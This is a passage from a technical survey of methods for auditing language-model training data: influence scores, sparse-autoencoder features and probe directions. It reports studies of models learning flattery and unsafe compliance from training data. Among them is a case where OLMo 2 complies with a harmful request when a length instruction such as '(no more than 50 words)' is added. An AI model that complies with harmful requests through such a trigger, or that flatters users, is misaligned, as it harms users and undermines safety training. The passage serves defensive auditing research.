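TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, avoids the Hessian by looking at the steps of training. With a learning rate of $\eta$, a training step on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on a query $q$ by $\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$. TracIn adds up these reductions over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

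$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

A positive score now means that the example promotes the behaviour.

Take a model with only two parameters, one checkpoint and a learning rate of 0.1. The query gradient is (1, 0), and two training examples have gradients (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0.2). The scores are

$$0.1\times(1\times0.5+0\times0.5)=0.05\quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\times(1\times(-1)+0\times0.2)=-0.1.$$

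A training step on the first example would make the query text slightly more likely, while a step on the second would make it less likely. An auditor who wants to remove the behaviour should therefore delete the first and keep the second.

TracIn tends to give higher scores to examples with large gradients. A third example with a gradient of (5, 50) would score 0.5, ten times as much as the first, although nearly all of its gradient points in a direction unrelated to the query. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. The first example then scores 0.71 and the third 0.10.

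LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 to choose instruction data for a particular task, uses this cosine. It first does a short warm-up run that trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. It then computes each training example's gradient and rescales it to reflect the optimiser's steps, since common optimisers adjust the step size for each parameter. Finally, it compresses the result to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients, and compares it with the query's gradient.

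At two bytes per number, the compression shrinks the gradient for a billion parameters from 2 gigabytes to 16 kilobytes. But the method still requires computing a gradient for every text. Jiao and colleagues spent about ten hours on eight GPUs comparing the gradients of a million web texts, then 1.5 hours training on the 10% they selected.

Researchers have responded by moving away from parameter gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes these gradients as noisy as well as computationally demanding, and uses the model's activations and their gradients instead. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* trains an encoder to produce embeddings specifically for attribution.

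### Attribution or word matching

If an auditor uses a flattering reply about a poem as the query, the highest-scoring examples may be about poems and contain no flattery. Texts that share words with the query require the model to predict many of the same tokens, so they plausibly have similar gradients. Kowal and colleagues argue that this biases single-query rankings towards shared wording, even when the auditor is interested in a broad behaviour such as flattery.

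Akyürek and colleagues (2022) tested ways to find the training texts behind a fact that a model states. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, matched or beat influence-based methods at this task. This weakens the case for influence-based methods, because BM25 doesn't use the model and takes very little compute.

But a text that states a fact usually shares words with a question about it, so a test of this kind gives word matching an advantage. It can't show whether attribution finds anything more. Jiao and colleagues therefore changed names in the supporting texts to closely related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. They did this consistently, so the altered texts gave a coherent but false account for a model to learn. They then measured the share of the supporting texts that each method placed in its top 50:

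| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31% | 24% | 31% |
| Similarity of activations | 38% | 55% | 63% |
| Gradient product (as in TracIn) | 47% | 47% | 23% |
| Cosine of gradients | 49% | 58% | 63% |
| LESS | 50% | 57% | 49% |
| EK-FAC | 47% | 49% | not run |

BM25 fell behind nearly every other method when it had fewer shared words to match. Attribution must therefore detect something besides wording, at least for facts. Jiao and colleagues also retrained models without the examples that the methods selected, and report that removing the examples found by attribution changed the models' answers most.

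However, the evidence for gradient methods is weaker than the evidence against BM25. On the largest model, comparing activations did as well as the best gradient method and better than LESS. Altering the names also left some shared wording, and BM25 still tended to rank at least one supporting text near the top. On Pythia, it did this about as well as EK-FAC.

Kowal and colleagues propose computing influence on a concept instead of a particular text, so that the results depend less on wording. The section on probes describes this proposal and a test in Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* that compares a probe with gradient-based methods.

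### Safe examples that resemble unsafe ones

An auditor searching for unsafe training data can use a few known unsafe examples as the query. Jiao and colleagues tested this by mixing fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a second version, they added safe examples that resemble unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. Developers include such refusals in training data to teach a model when to decline.

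They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the auditor goes down the list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score below 0.01 here because so few of the examples are unsafe. These are averages over three sources of unsafe examples:

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
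| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Similarity of activations, Llama 8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, Llama 1B | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LESS, Llama 8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 1B | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The look-alike refusals hardly affected the classifiers but sharply reduced the scores of the attribution methods. They share their subject and much of their vocabulary with the unsafe examples, so this is another case of the shared-wording problem. It can be harmful here because a developer who deleted the examples LESS ranked highest would remove some of those that teach the model to refuse.

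A good moderation classifier is the better tool for familiar kinds of harm. Attribution makes more sense when no classifier exists for the problem and the auditor has only a few examples of it.

### DABUF

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with DATE-LM, had already reported a more favourable result. It proposed DABUF, a method that scores examples in much the same way as LESS, with the main change being to the query. An unsafe reply consists largely of harmless words, and the gradients from those words can outweigh the gradients from the few that make it unsafe.

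For long replies, DABUF therefore uses confirmed unsafe training examples as the query instead of the model's own output. To find these examples, Llama Guard first flags suspects in the training data, always fewer than 200, and people read them and keep the ones that are unsafe. DABUF then ranks the entire dataset by similarity to this confirmed set.

The researchers tested it on 41,573 ordinary conversations, plus 97 unsafe examples and 127 safe refusals from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. In a second test, they replaced the ToxicChat examples with 65 unsafe and 121 safe examples from XSTest-Response, a set of model replies to safety test prompts. The paper reports that less than 0.025% of the examples were unsafe, but these counts give 0.23% for the first test and 0.16% for the second.

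On ToxicChat, DABUF reached an AUPRC of 0.52 with Llama 3 and 0.49 with Gemma 2, compared with 0.45 for Wildguard and 0.30 for Llama Guard. On XSTest-Response, it reached 0.74 with Llama 3 and 0.64 with Gemma 2, lower than both classifiers (0.86 for Wildguard and 0.83 for Llama Guard).

The ToxicChat comparison also favours DABUF, which had human help that the classifiers lacked. People had already reviewed some of the unsafe examples, and the published formulas for precision and recall don't exclude those examples. A fairer comparison would use Llama Guard with the same people checking its flags.

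Pan and colleagues then removed each method's top 100 examples, retrained the models and counted how many held-out unsafe prompts still got an unsafe reply:

| Model and test | Nothing removed | Llama Guard's top 100 removed | Wildguard's top 100 removed | DABUF's top 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ToxicChat (30 prompts) | 28 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Llama 3, XSTest-Response (20 prompts) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
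| Gemma 2, ToxicChat (30 prompts) | 27 | 27 | 24 | 20 |
| Gemma 2, XSTest-Response (20 prompts) | 20 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

DABUF has the lowest count in every row, but its lead over Wildguard is only one or two prompts in three of them. In the second row, DABUF and Llama Guard both had 57 unsafe examples in their top 100, yet Llama Guard's retrained model failed on ten prompts and DABUF's on only one. Pan and colleagues would say this is because attribution finds the unsafe examples that affect the model most. Llama Guard's other 43 flags may also have included more of the safe refusals, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

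DABUF's second task was gender bias, which most moderation classifiers don't cover. The researchers added 150 biased pairs of biographies and occupations to 10,000 ordinary ones. Since the model's answers were short, they used 50 of its biased answers directly as the query. Of DABUF's top 100 examples, 61 were biased with Llama 3 and 67 with Gemma 2. The only rival in this test was an embedding tool, which found 50. (Its reported AUPRC of 0.089 is hard to reconcile with that, since 50 correct flags in the first 100 would give at least 0.10.)

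Bias after retraining was measured as the gap between how often the model correctly identified male and female physicians. Removing DABUF's top 100 examples reduced the gap from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma 2, the same as for a model that had never seen the biased pairs. For Llama 3, the gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14, compared with 0.04 for the model without the biased pairs. Most of Llama 3's bias remained after 61 biased examples were removed, presumably because the other 89 were still in the data.

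A revised version of the paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, appeared at a conference in 2026. Its method reduces the noise from neutral words in the representations of both the training examples and the query. The paper reports better results than moderation classifiers on the same two tasks.

### Behaviours with no identifiable source

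In all these filtering tests, researchers had planted the examples responsible, so they knew there was something to find. Rosser and Lee began *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* with a test of the same kind. They mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave in other areas too. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest.

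EK-FAC caught 70.8% of the bad examples, while a language model that read and scored each text caught 97.3%. After retraining on data filtered with EK-FAC, the rate of misaligned answers was 12.2%, compared with 13.9% after random removal and 18.7% with nothing removed. Filtering with the language model reduced the rate to zero.

The researchers next looked at seven behaviours that a version of Olmo 3 had picked up from ordinary fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored all 25,000 training examples for each behaviour, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, no method reliably did better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the highest-scoring 10% did not make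 the model say such things less often. When they deleted every bold marker from the training data, the model still used bold type as often as before.

Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Filtering reduced it, and adding the flagged examples to a dataset of coding problems brought it back.

Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the other behaviours, although those problems have little to do with politics or feelings. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. They used a shortened version of the fine-tuning process, so filtering might have different effects in the full version.

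If they are right, an auditor would have to search the earlier data, including the 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's middle stage. Scoring that stage for a single query would take nearly four years, assuming 1,000 tokens per example and the speed that Kowal and colleagues measured for influence functions.

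## Auditing data with sparse autoencoder features

Training data attribution starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. An auditor without such a behaviour to trace can instead use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to list the properties of each text in a dataset, then look for properties that are unexpectedly common or that occur together for no good reason.

### Turning activations into features

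When a language model reads a text, it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of thousands of numbers. A single number in that list rarely means anything on its own, because the model uses it for many unrelated ideas. An SAE converts the list into a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero and each entry ideally stands for one idea. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

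The encoding formula on the left multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a function $\sigma$ that turns low values into zeros. Each entry of $a$ is a feature, and a feature is active when its value isn't zero. Each feature has its own direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction formula on the right multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's value and adds the results.

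Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ resemble $x$ while keeping most features inactive. One version that Peng and colleagues describe minimises

$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1,$$

where the second term adds up the sizes of the feature values and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. Another version has no penalty and simply keeps the $K$ largest values.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features together can rebuild the activation with values of 3 and 4, and the third can rebuild it alone with a value of 5. Both solutions have zero error, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the pair and $5\lambda$ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If texts about dogs often produce activations in that direction, the SAE ends up with a feature for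 dogs, even though no texts were labelled as being about dogs.

Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features from the interpretability company Goodfire. It was trained on the activations of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, as that model processed a large set of real chatbot conversations. The auditor needs only this "reader" model, which can differ from both the model that wrote the texts and the model that will be trained on them.

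The features have no names, so a language model is given ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, and describes what the first ten have in common, such as "mentions of dogs". These descriptions can be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that reliably responded to Italian subjects but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor therefore has to read some of the texts that activate a feature before relying on its description.

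### A codebook learned from data

The SAE produces a list of feature values for every token, but an auditor usually wants one list per document. Jiang and colleagues take the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text. With made-up numbers, a four-word document might look like this:

| Feature | My | dog | barks | loudly | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of dogs | 0 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.2 |
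| Loud sounds | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Legal language | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For most purposes, they then record only whether each feature's value is above zero. This document has the features for dogs and loud sounds but not the one for legal language.

The result resembles the spreadsheet that human coders fill in, with a row for each text and a column for each category. The SAE has tens of thousands of categories and applies them all in one pass. However, it has no rules for borderline cases, and once training has fixed the categories, someone has to guess the definition of each one from examples.

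A feature also needs to activate on only one token to mark a whole document, so longer texts are more likely to be marked, just as they are more likely to contain a word from a blocklist. If one dataset has much longer texts than another, many features will appear more common in it for that reason alone.

Like a topic model, an SAE describes each document by a few items from a learned list. Unlike LDA's topics, SAE features come from a model that processes words in context, so they can capture tone or how an argument proceeds. Peng and colleagues argue that topic models and keywords can't precisely express the range of ideas in a text, and that SAEs could replace them in much of social science.

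The auditor can also choose which features to use. Embeddings had sorted Jiang and colleagues' 1,000 maths solutions by subject, even when the researchers asked for reasoning styles. They then kept only the 500 SAE features whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning" and clustered the solutions again. One group used words such as "First" and "Then", another used connectors such as "so" and "since", and a third was more direct. A language model given only descriptions of the groups put 75%, 55% and 73% of the solutions in the right group, compared with up to 98% for the groups based on subject.

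Features can also help an auditor find texts that have a property without mentioning it. When the researchers searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned a faulty text that kept repeating itself.

### Comparing datasets

Dataset diffing means finding the properties that are more frequent in one dataset than in another. With an SAE, this mostly means subtracting each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other. If a feature is present in 300 of 1,000 texts in one dataset and 100 of 1,000 in the other, the difference is 20 percentage points. To compare one dataset with several others, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest frequency among the others, so a feature scores well only if it is much more frequent in the first dataset than in any of the others.

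They take the 200 features with the largest differences, write new descriptions for them, and have a language model condense these into at most ten claims. Another model then reads every text and judges whether each claim applies to it. This step matters because a claim can be false even when the difference in the feature is real.

They compared the method with their two language-model methods, which summarise or cluster a list of differences. These are the tokens each method used to produce its claims:

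| Comparison | SAE | LLM with summaries | LLM with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna, the model it came from | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Prompts with and without a note about testing or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The SAE method used roughly half as many tokens as the other methods in the two-way comparisons, and an eighth to a seventh as many when there were ten chatbots. It saves the most tokens when there are many datasets because the SAE processes each response once and the auditor can reuse the features, whereas the other methods process the responses again for every comparison. The table doesn't list prices. Many of the SAE method's tokens go through a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while the other methods mostly use Gemini 2.5 Flash,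 a cheaper kind of model from 2025.

Jiang and colleagues report that the SAE's claims described bigger differences on average, but the best claims were often similar across methods. The SAE's top finding about the chatbot Grok-4 was that it offered further help 46 points more often than any other model, and the method that clustered differences found the same thing. The SAE was more clearly useful for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It found that this model's responses contained garbled characters 35 points more often than any other model's, which neither of the other methods listed. An auditor would want to know about garbled text, but a language model comparing two answers is probably influenced more by their content and style than by a few broken symbols.

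When the researchers knew the right answer, the SAE had no clear advantage over GPT-5. The tests were to identify the genre of a set of film descriptions and the tone in which a model had been told to answer. A judge gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a related one. The SAE averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. GPT-5, which read both sets and wrote a sentence about the main difference, averaged 0.90 and 0.78. The SAE also had more chances to be right, since the judge considered its top five features but only one sentence from GPT-5. For an obvious difference between two datasets, asking a good language model may be enough.

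### Finding planted correlations

Jiang and colleagues find correlations within a single dataset by calculating the normalised mutual information of pairs of features. About 61,500 described features form 1.9 billion possible pairs, more than the words in a 50,000-word vocabulary do. As with words, most high-scoring pairs are uninteresting, so the researchers keep pairs that often occur together but whose descriptions have dissimilar embeddings. They also discard features for ordinary grammar and formatting.

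In a test with 10 planted texts among 990 ordinary ones, a language model's results varied from run to run. The SAE's list of suspicious feature pairs included matches for each planted pattern, such as a feature for Slavic languages paired with one for emojis.

In a larger test with 10,000 texts, they varied the number of planted ones and had a language model read the corpus in ten batches of 1,000. These are the numbers of batches in which it noticed each pattern:

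| Planted pattern | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian with emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball rules with slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economic opinions in academic style | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economic opinions with a conservative slant | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The SAE method again recovered the patterns, and more of the listed pairs were relevant as the planted share rose. But the researchers identified the relevant pairs with keywords such as "croatian" and "emoji", which they could choose only because they had planted the texts. The test therefore shows that the right pairs were on the list, but not that an auditor would have recognised them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes some manual effort.

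They also tested whether the listed pairs were correlated in real data. They had a language model judge which of 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 documents from the Pile had each property, then recalculated the scores. The SAE's pairs held up better than those proposed by a language model or found by a topic model with 100 topics.

In the comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse. Some pairs in the Pile had more innocent explanations. For example, question-and-answer features occurred with software features because the corpus includes Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An auditor still has to decide which correlations are a problem.

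### The phrase in Tulu 3's data

The clearest case of an SAE exposing an unknown fault is Tulu 3's tendency to write "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of the model's fine-tuning examples and looked for prompt features that often occurred with particular response features. Prompts with features for maths, lists and mathematical notation tended to have responses with a feature for "hope". This combination was strange, so the researchers read the examples behind it and found the phrase at the end of many maths answers.

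They then compared the maths prompts whose answers contained the phrase with other prompts, and found five properties that might trigger the phrase, including having several numbered parts and being about a named character. Since a correlation in the data doesn't prove that the model learned it, they tested Tulu 3 on new prompts with different combinations of these properties.

The model did write the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and a character. Some coding prompts with the same properties also triggered it, so the model had learned to connect the phrase with the format and not only with maths. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned from the same base, never wrote it.

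A language model that read the same 10,000 examples in batches proposed 100 correlations, but not this one. The test mostly used a model that is now more than a year old, so a current one might do better. Word statistics could also have found a fixed phrase like "I hope it is correct", which would rank highly in any comparison between maths answers and other answers. However, someone would first have to think of making that comparison.

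The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu 3's developers gave to the model that generated the maths answers. It isn't clear whether they wanted Tulu 3 to learn the phrase.

### Features that are missing

An SAE audit can find only properties that the SAE has a feature for. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's SAE. They think the other 4,015 may be missing because Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features".

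This matters a great deal if the audit is about harm. If one dataset contains many more threats than another but the supplier has removed the feature for threats, the comparison would show no difference on threats, just as it would for two clean datasets. Related features might still reveal the problem, as the features for offensive language did in the internet comments. A list of the remaining features doesn't show which kinds of harm the SAE covers poorly, but an auditor could find out by running the SAE on texts that people have already coded as harmful and checking which of them activate a relevant feature.

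Having too few features in the SAE can cause similar gaps. The researchers repeated the planted-text test with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. An SAE with about 65,000 features recovered some of the patterns, along with a lot of noise, but an SAE with about 16,000 recovered none. The smaller SAE had no feature with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its description, so it couldn't have revealed that the Croatian texts were full of emojis.

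The SAE's training data also matters. Searches by property worked better on chatbot responses, which resemble that data, than on some collections of biology abstracts and short stories. A harm audit of web pages or program code might need an SAE trained on unfiltered data of the same kind.

### Explaining preference labels

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues train a small SAE for each preference dataset instead of using a general-purpose one. For every pair of responses, they subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They train the SAE on these differences, so its features describe how two responses differ rather than what each contains.

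The autoencoder has only 32 features, of which four are active for an average pair. A positive value means that response A has more of a property, such as emojis, and a negative value means that response B does. The researchers found that additional features were mostly redundant. They chose the number of features as one would choose the number of topics in a topic model, and they say that more varied datasets may need more features.

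A language model describes each feature from five pairs of responses where the feature has a high value. Another model labels 300 other pairs by whether the description fits response A or response B better, and the researchers drop the feature if these labels don't correlate with the feature's values. They can do all this before collecting any votes. The features show which preferences the dataset can measure. For example, if both responses in every pair are polite, votes can't show whether people prefer politeness.

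To find out what voters preferred, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma\ell).$$

Here $y=1$ means that the voter chose A, $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\sigma$ is now the function that converts any number into a probability. A positive $\beta$ means that voters tended to choose the response with more of the property, after allowing for length.

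To see how much of the voting the 32 features explain, the researchers compared them with a reward model, a language model trained to predict the preferred response. They scored both by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so whatever else decided the votes in HH-RLHF would not show up in this audit.

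On LMArena, the strongest preference was voters' dislike of refusals, and three of the five strongest preferences were potentially unsafe. The method also found a likely spurious correlation in Community Alignment, a dataset about values. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of it where it is relevant.

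### Flipping a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues then tried to repair the LMArena data. They trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the original votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, which requires picking the best of several responses. On the safety questions, the model was right only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned from the votes to prefer unsafe answers.

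The researchers sorted the pairs by the value of the refusal feature and flipped the labels of the 1,000 most extreme ones, so that the refusal became the preferred response. After training on the edited data, the reward model got 46.2% of the safety questions right. Its scores in other areas, such as maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

Confident learning would probably have missed these labels, because voters preferred answers to refusals so consistently that a model trained on the votes would predict the same choices. The voters wanted an answer and chose the response that gave one, so a developer who flips their labels is deliberately overruling them rather than correcting a mistake.

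The experiment compared flipping these labels with leaving them unchanged, so it doesn't show that the SAE was the best way to choose which labels to flip. The SAE revealed that refusals were worth searching for, but once an auditor knows that, a language model could search for them directly.

Inverse Constitutional AI, which has language models propose principles and check them, apparently didn't reveal this. When Movva and colleagues ran it on five datasets, none of its features for LMArena pointed to unsafe responses, and some were vaguer, such as addressing the request with "creativity and clarity". The researchers also took each method's top ten features for each dataset and counted how many still predicted the votes when they were all in the same regression. The count was 43 of 50 for the SAE method and 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI.

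The SAE method's count is 1.5 times as high, but these counts measure statistical significance, and a very weak preference can be significant in a large dataset. The SAE method also had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each method had eight significant features. When the researchers put both methods' features into one regression, all eight from Inverse Constitutional AI remained significant, but only four from the SAE did. Across all five datasets, each method contributed features that the other lacked, so an auditor with the resources has reason to run both.

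In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also use SAE features to find what separates preferred from rejected responses, this time in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. They found that training on Dolci made the model easier to trick into harmful answers than it had been after fine-tuning alone. The data also encouraged flattery and heavily formatted answers.

Instead of changing labels, a developer can tell the training process to ignore a property. If $r$ is the reward for a response and $s$ measures how strongly the response has the unwanted property, the developer can train on

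$$r'=r-\lambda s,$$

so that the model no longer gains from showing the property. Bhalla and colleagues also tried deleting the relevant text, steering the model's activations during training, and adding a prompt that asks for the property so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit.

To test these remedies, the researchers planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the prompts at each of two training stages, which was enough for Llama 3.1 8B to learn each trait. The remedies reduced the traits substantially, although deleting individual tokens was less reliable when a trait ran through a whole response. Because the researchers already knew which traits they had planted, this experiment tested how well the remedies work but not how well the method finds unknown problems in the data.

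### The dispute over simple probes

Kantamneni and colleagues doubt that SAEs add much to simpler methods. They collected 113 tasks, such as judging whether a headline was on the front page or whether a social media post was happy. For each task, they trained two logistic regressions, one on the activations of Gemma 2 9B (a simple probe) and one on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes.

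The study tested whether adding the SAE to several ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, it selected the method that did best on validation data and measured that method on separate test data. The SAE was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it to the options slightly lowered the average test score. It also didn't help when there were few examples or when one class was rare, and it did no better than the simple probe when some labels were wrong.

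A sparse autoencoder feature that works in one language may not work in another. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. An auditor using this feature to compare an English corpus with a French one could wrongly conclude that the French corpus mentions living rooms less often.

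These probes used only the last token of each text, whereas Jiang and colleagues use the highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried that on 60 of the tasks, and the SAE beat the simple probe in 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. The SAE's share fell to 8.7% when they gave the simple probe a better way to combine tokens, so some of the SAE's apparent success had come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

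Peng and colleagues accept these results but think they concern the wrong task. An SAE's features are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information than the activations do, and a probe with enough labelled examples should do at least as well. But someone has to choose what the probe detects. The SAE produces a list of possibilities, and an auditor can pick the ones that answer a question such as which properties predict a vote.

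Errors also matter less in discovery. If a feature misses half the texts with a property, a detector based on it has a recall of 50%. An auditor who uses the feature only as a hint can write down the property, have a language model label the texts for it, and stop using the feature. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study by Movva and others on what makes people click on headlines. In that study, an SAE produced more significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or topic modeling did. The study shares authors with Peng and colleagues' paper. Jiang and colleagues' results are more independent, and one of their authors, Neel Nanda, also worked on the critical study.

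However, two of Kantamneni and colleagues' cases don't fit the division between known and unknown problems. They noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text didn't match many of the labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that mostly responded to punctuation predicted the author with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

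The SAE revealed both of these previously unknown problems, but the researchers then found that simple probes could have revealed them too. The sentences on which the CoLA probe disagreed with the labels were also mostly ungrammatical. The researchers interpreted the other probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

Both datasets had labels that a probe could learn from, but Tulu 3's fine-tuning data did not. To find the phrase with a probe, an auditor would have needed to know which two groups of examples to separate. The evidence for SAEs is therefore stronger for datasets without labels than for unknown problems in general. Peng and colleagues also concede that some researchers consider known problems more important. Those researchers have a strong case for familiar kinds of harm, where good classifiers exist.

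Even when labels are available, a single SAE feature can have an advantage over a probe. On the CoLA sentences whose labels the language models rejected, the feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the language models far more often than the simple probe did. The probe was trained on the wrong labels, while the SAE was trained without labels. A probe also combines everything that separates two classes into one direction, so an obvious fault such as the final full stop can hide a subtler one. The two can appear as separate features in an SAE, whereas an auditor using a probe would have to remove the full stops, retrain the probe, and check what it relies on next.

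## Auditing data with probe directions

An auditor who already knows which property to look for can build a probe, a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to that property, and use the probe to rank every training example. This doesn't require an SAE's list of tens of thousands of features.

### Persona vectors

The simplest way to build a probe is by subtraction. To detect flattery, the auditor collects answers that flatter the user and answers to the same questions that don't. A model reads both groups, and the auditor averages its activations at one layer over each group. The probe is the difference:

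$$v=\bar a_{\text{flattering}}-\bar a_{\text{neutral}}.$$

Both groups answer the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out and mostly the flattery remains.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used this method to build what they called persona vectors, directions for character traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Their procedure is automatic and needs only a description of the trait in words, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

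To score a training example, the auditor projects its activation onto the probe. Suppose activations have two numbers and the probe, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). The table compares two training examples with the answers the model would have written itself:

| | Activation for the training answer | Activation for the model's own answer | Projection of the training answer | Difference between the projections |
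|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Example 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 4) | 6.2 | 0.6 |

Example 2 is more flattering, but the model's own answer to that prompt is already almost as flattering, so training on it should change the model little. Example 1 should change it more. Chen and colleagues therefore scored data by the difference between the projections, which requires the model to write its own answer to every prompt.

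According to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*, this score strongly predicted how a model would change in training. The researchers also used the score to find problematic examples that a language model had missed, which is a good reason to use a probe alongside an LLM filter. This doesn't show which of the two catches more, because the filter may also catch examples that the probe misses.

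### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

In a study published by Goodfire in 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared a probe with other methods on a problem that nobody had deliberately introduced. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in probes doing well, though Xiao and Aranguri also report the settings in which probes did worse.

The fault is in OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Its developers first fine-tuned it on example answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the accepted response in each preference pair over the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added "(no more than 50 words)". That was an extreme case. Across 120 harmful requests with such formatting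 instructions, the average rate of harmful answers rose from close to zero before DPO to 7.6% after it.

The DPO data contains 378,341 pairs. To build them, the developers sampled responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the best response as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. A grader that rewards following instructions could well score a harmful answer above a refusal.

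To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri found 150 harmful requests that triggered the fault only when a formatting instruction was present. For each request $p_i$, they took a harmful answer $r_i^{\text{after}}$ from the DPO model and a harmless one $r_i^{\text{before}}$ from the earlier model. They had the earlier model read both and averaged its activations over each answer:

$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[\bar a(p_i,r_i^{\text{after}})-\bar a(p_i,r_i^{\text{before}})\big].$$

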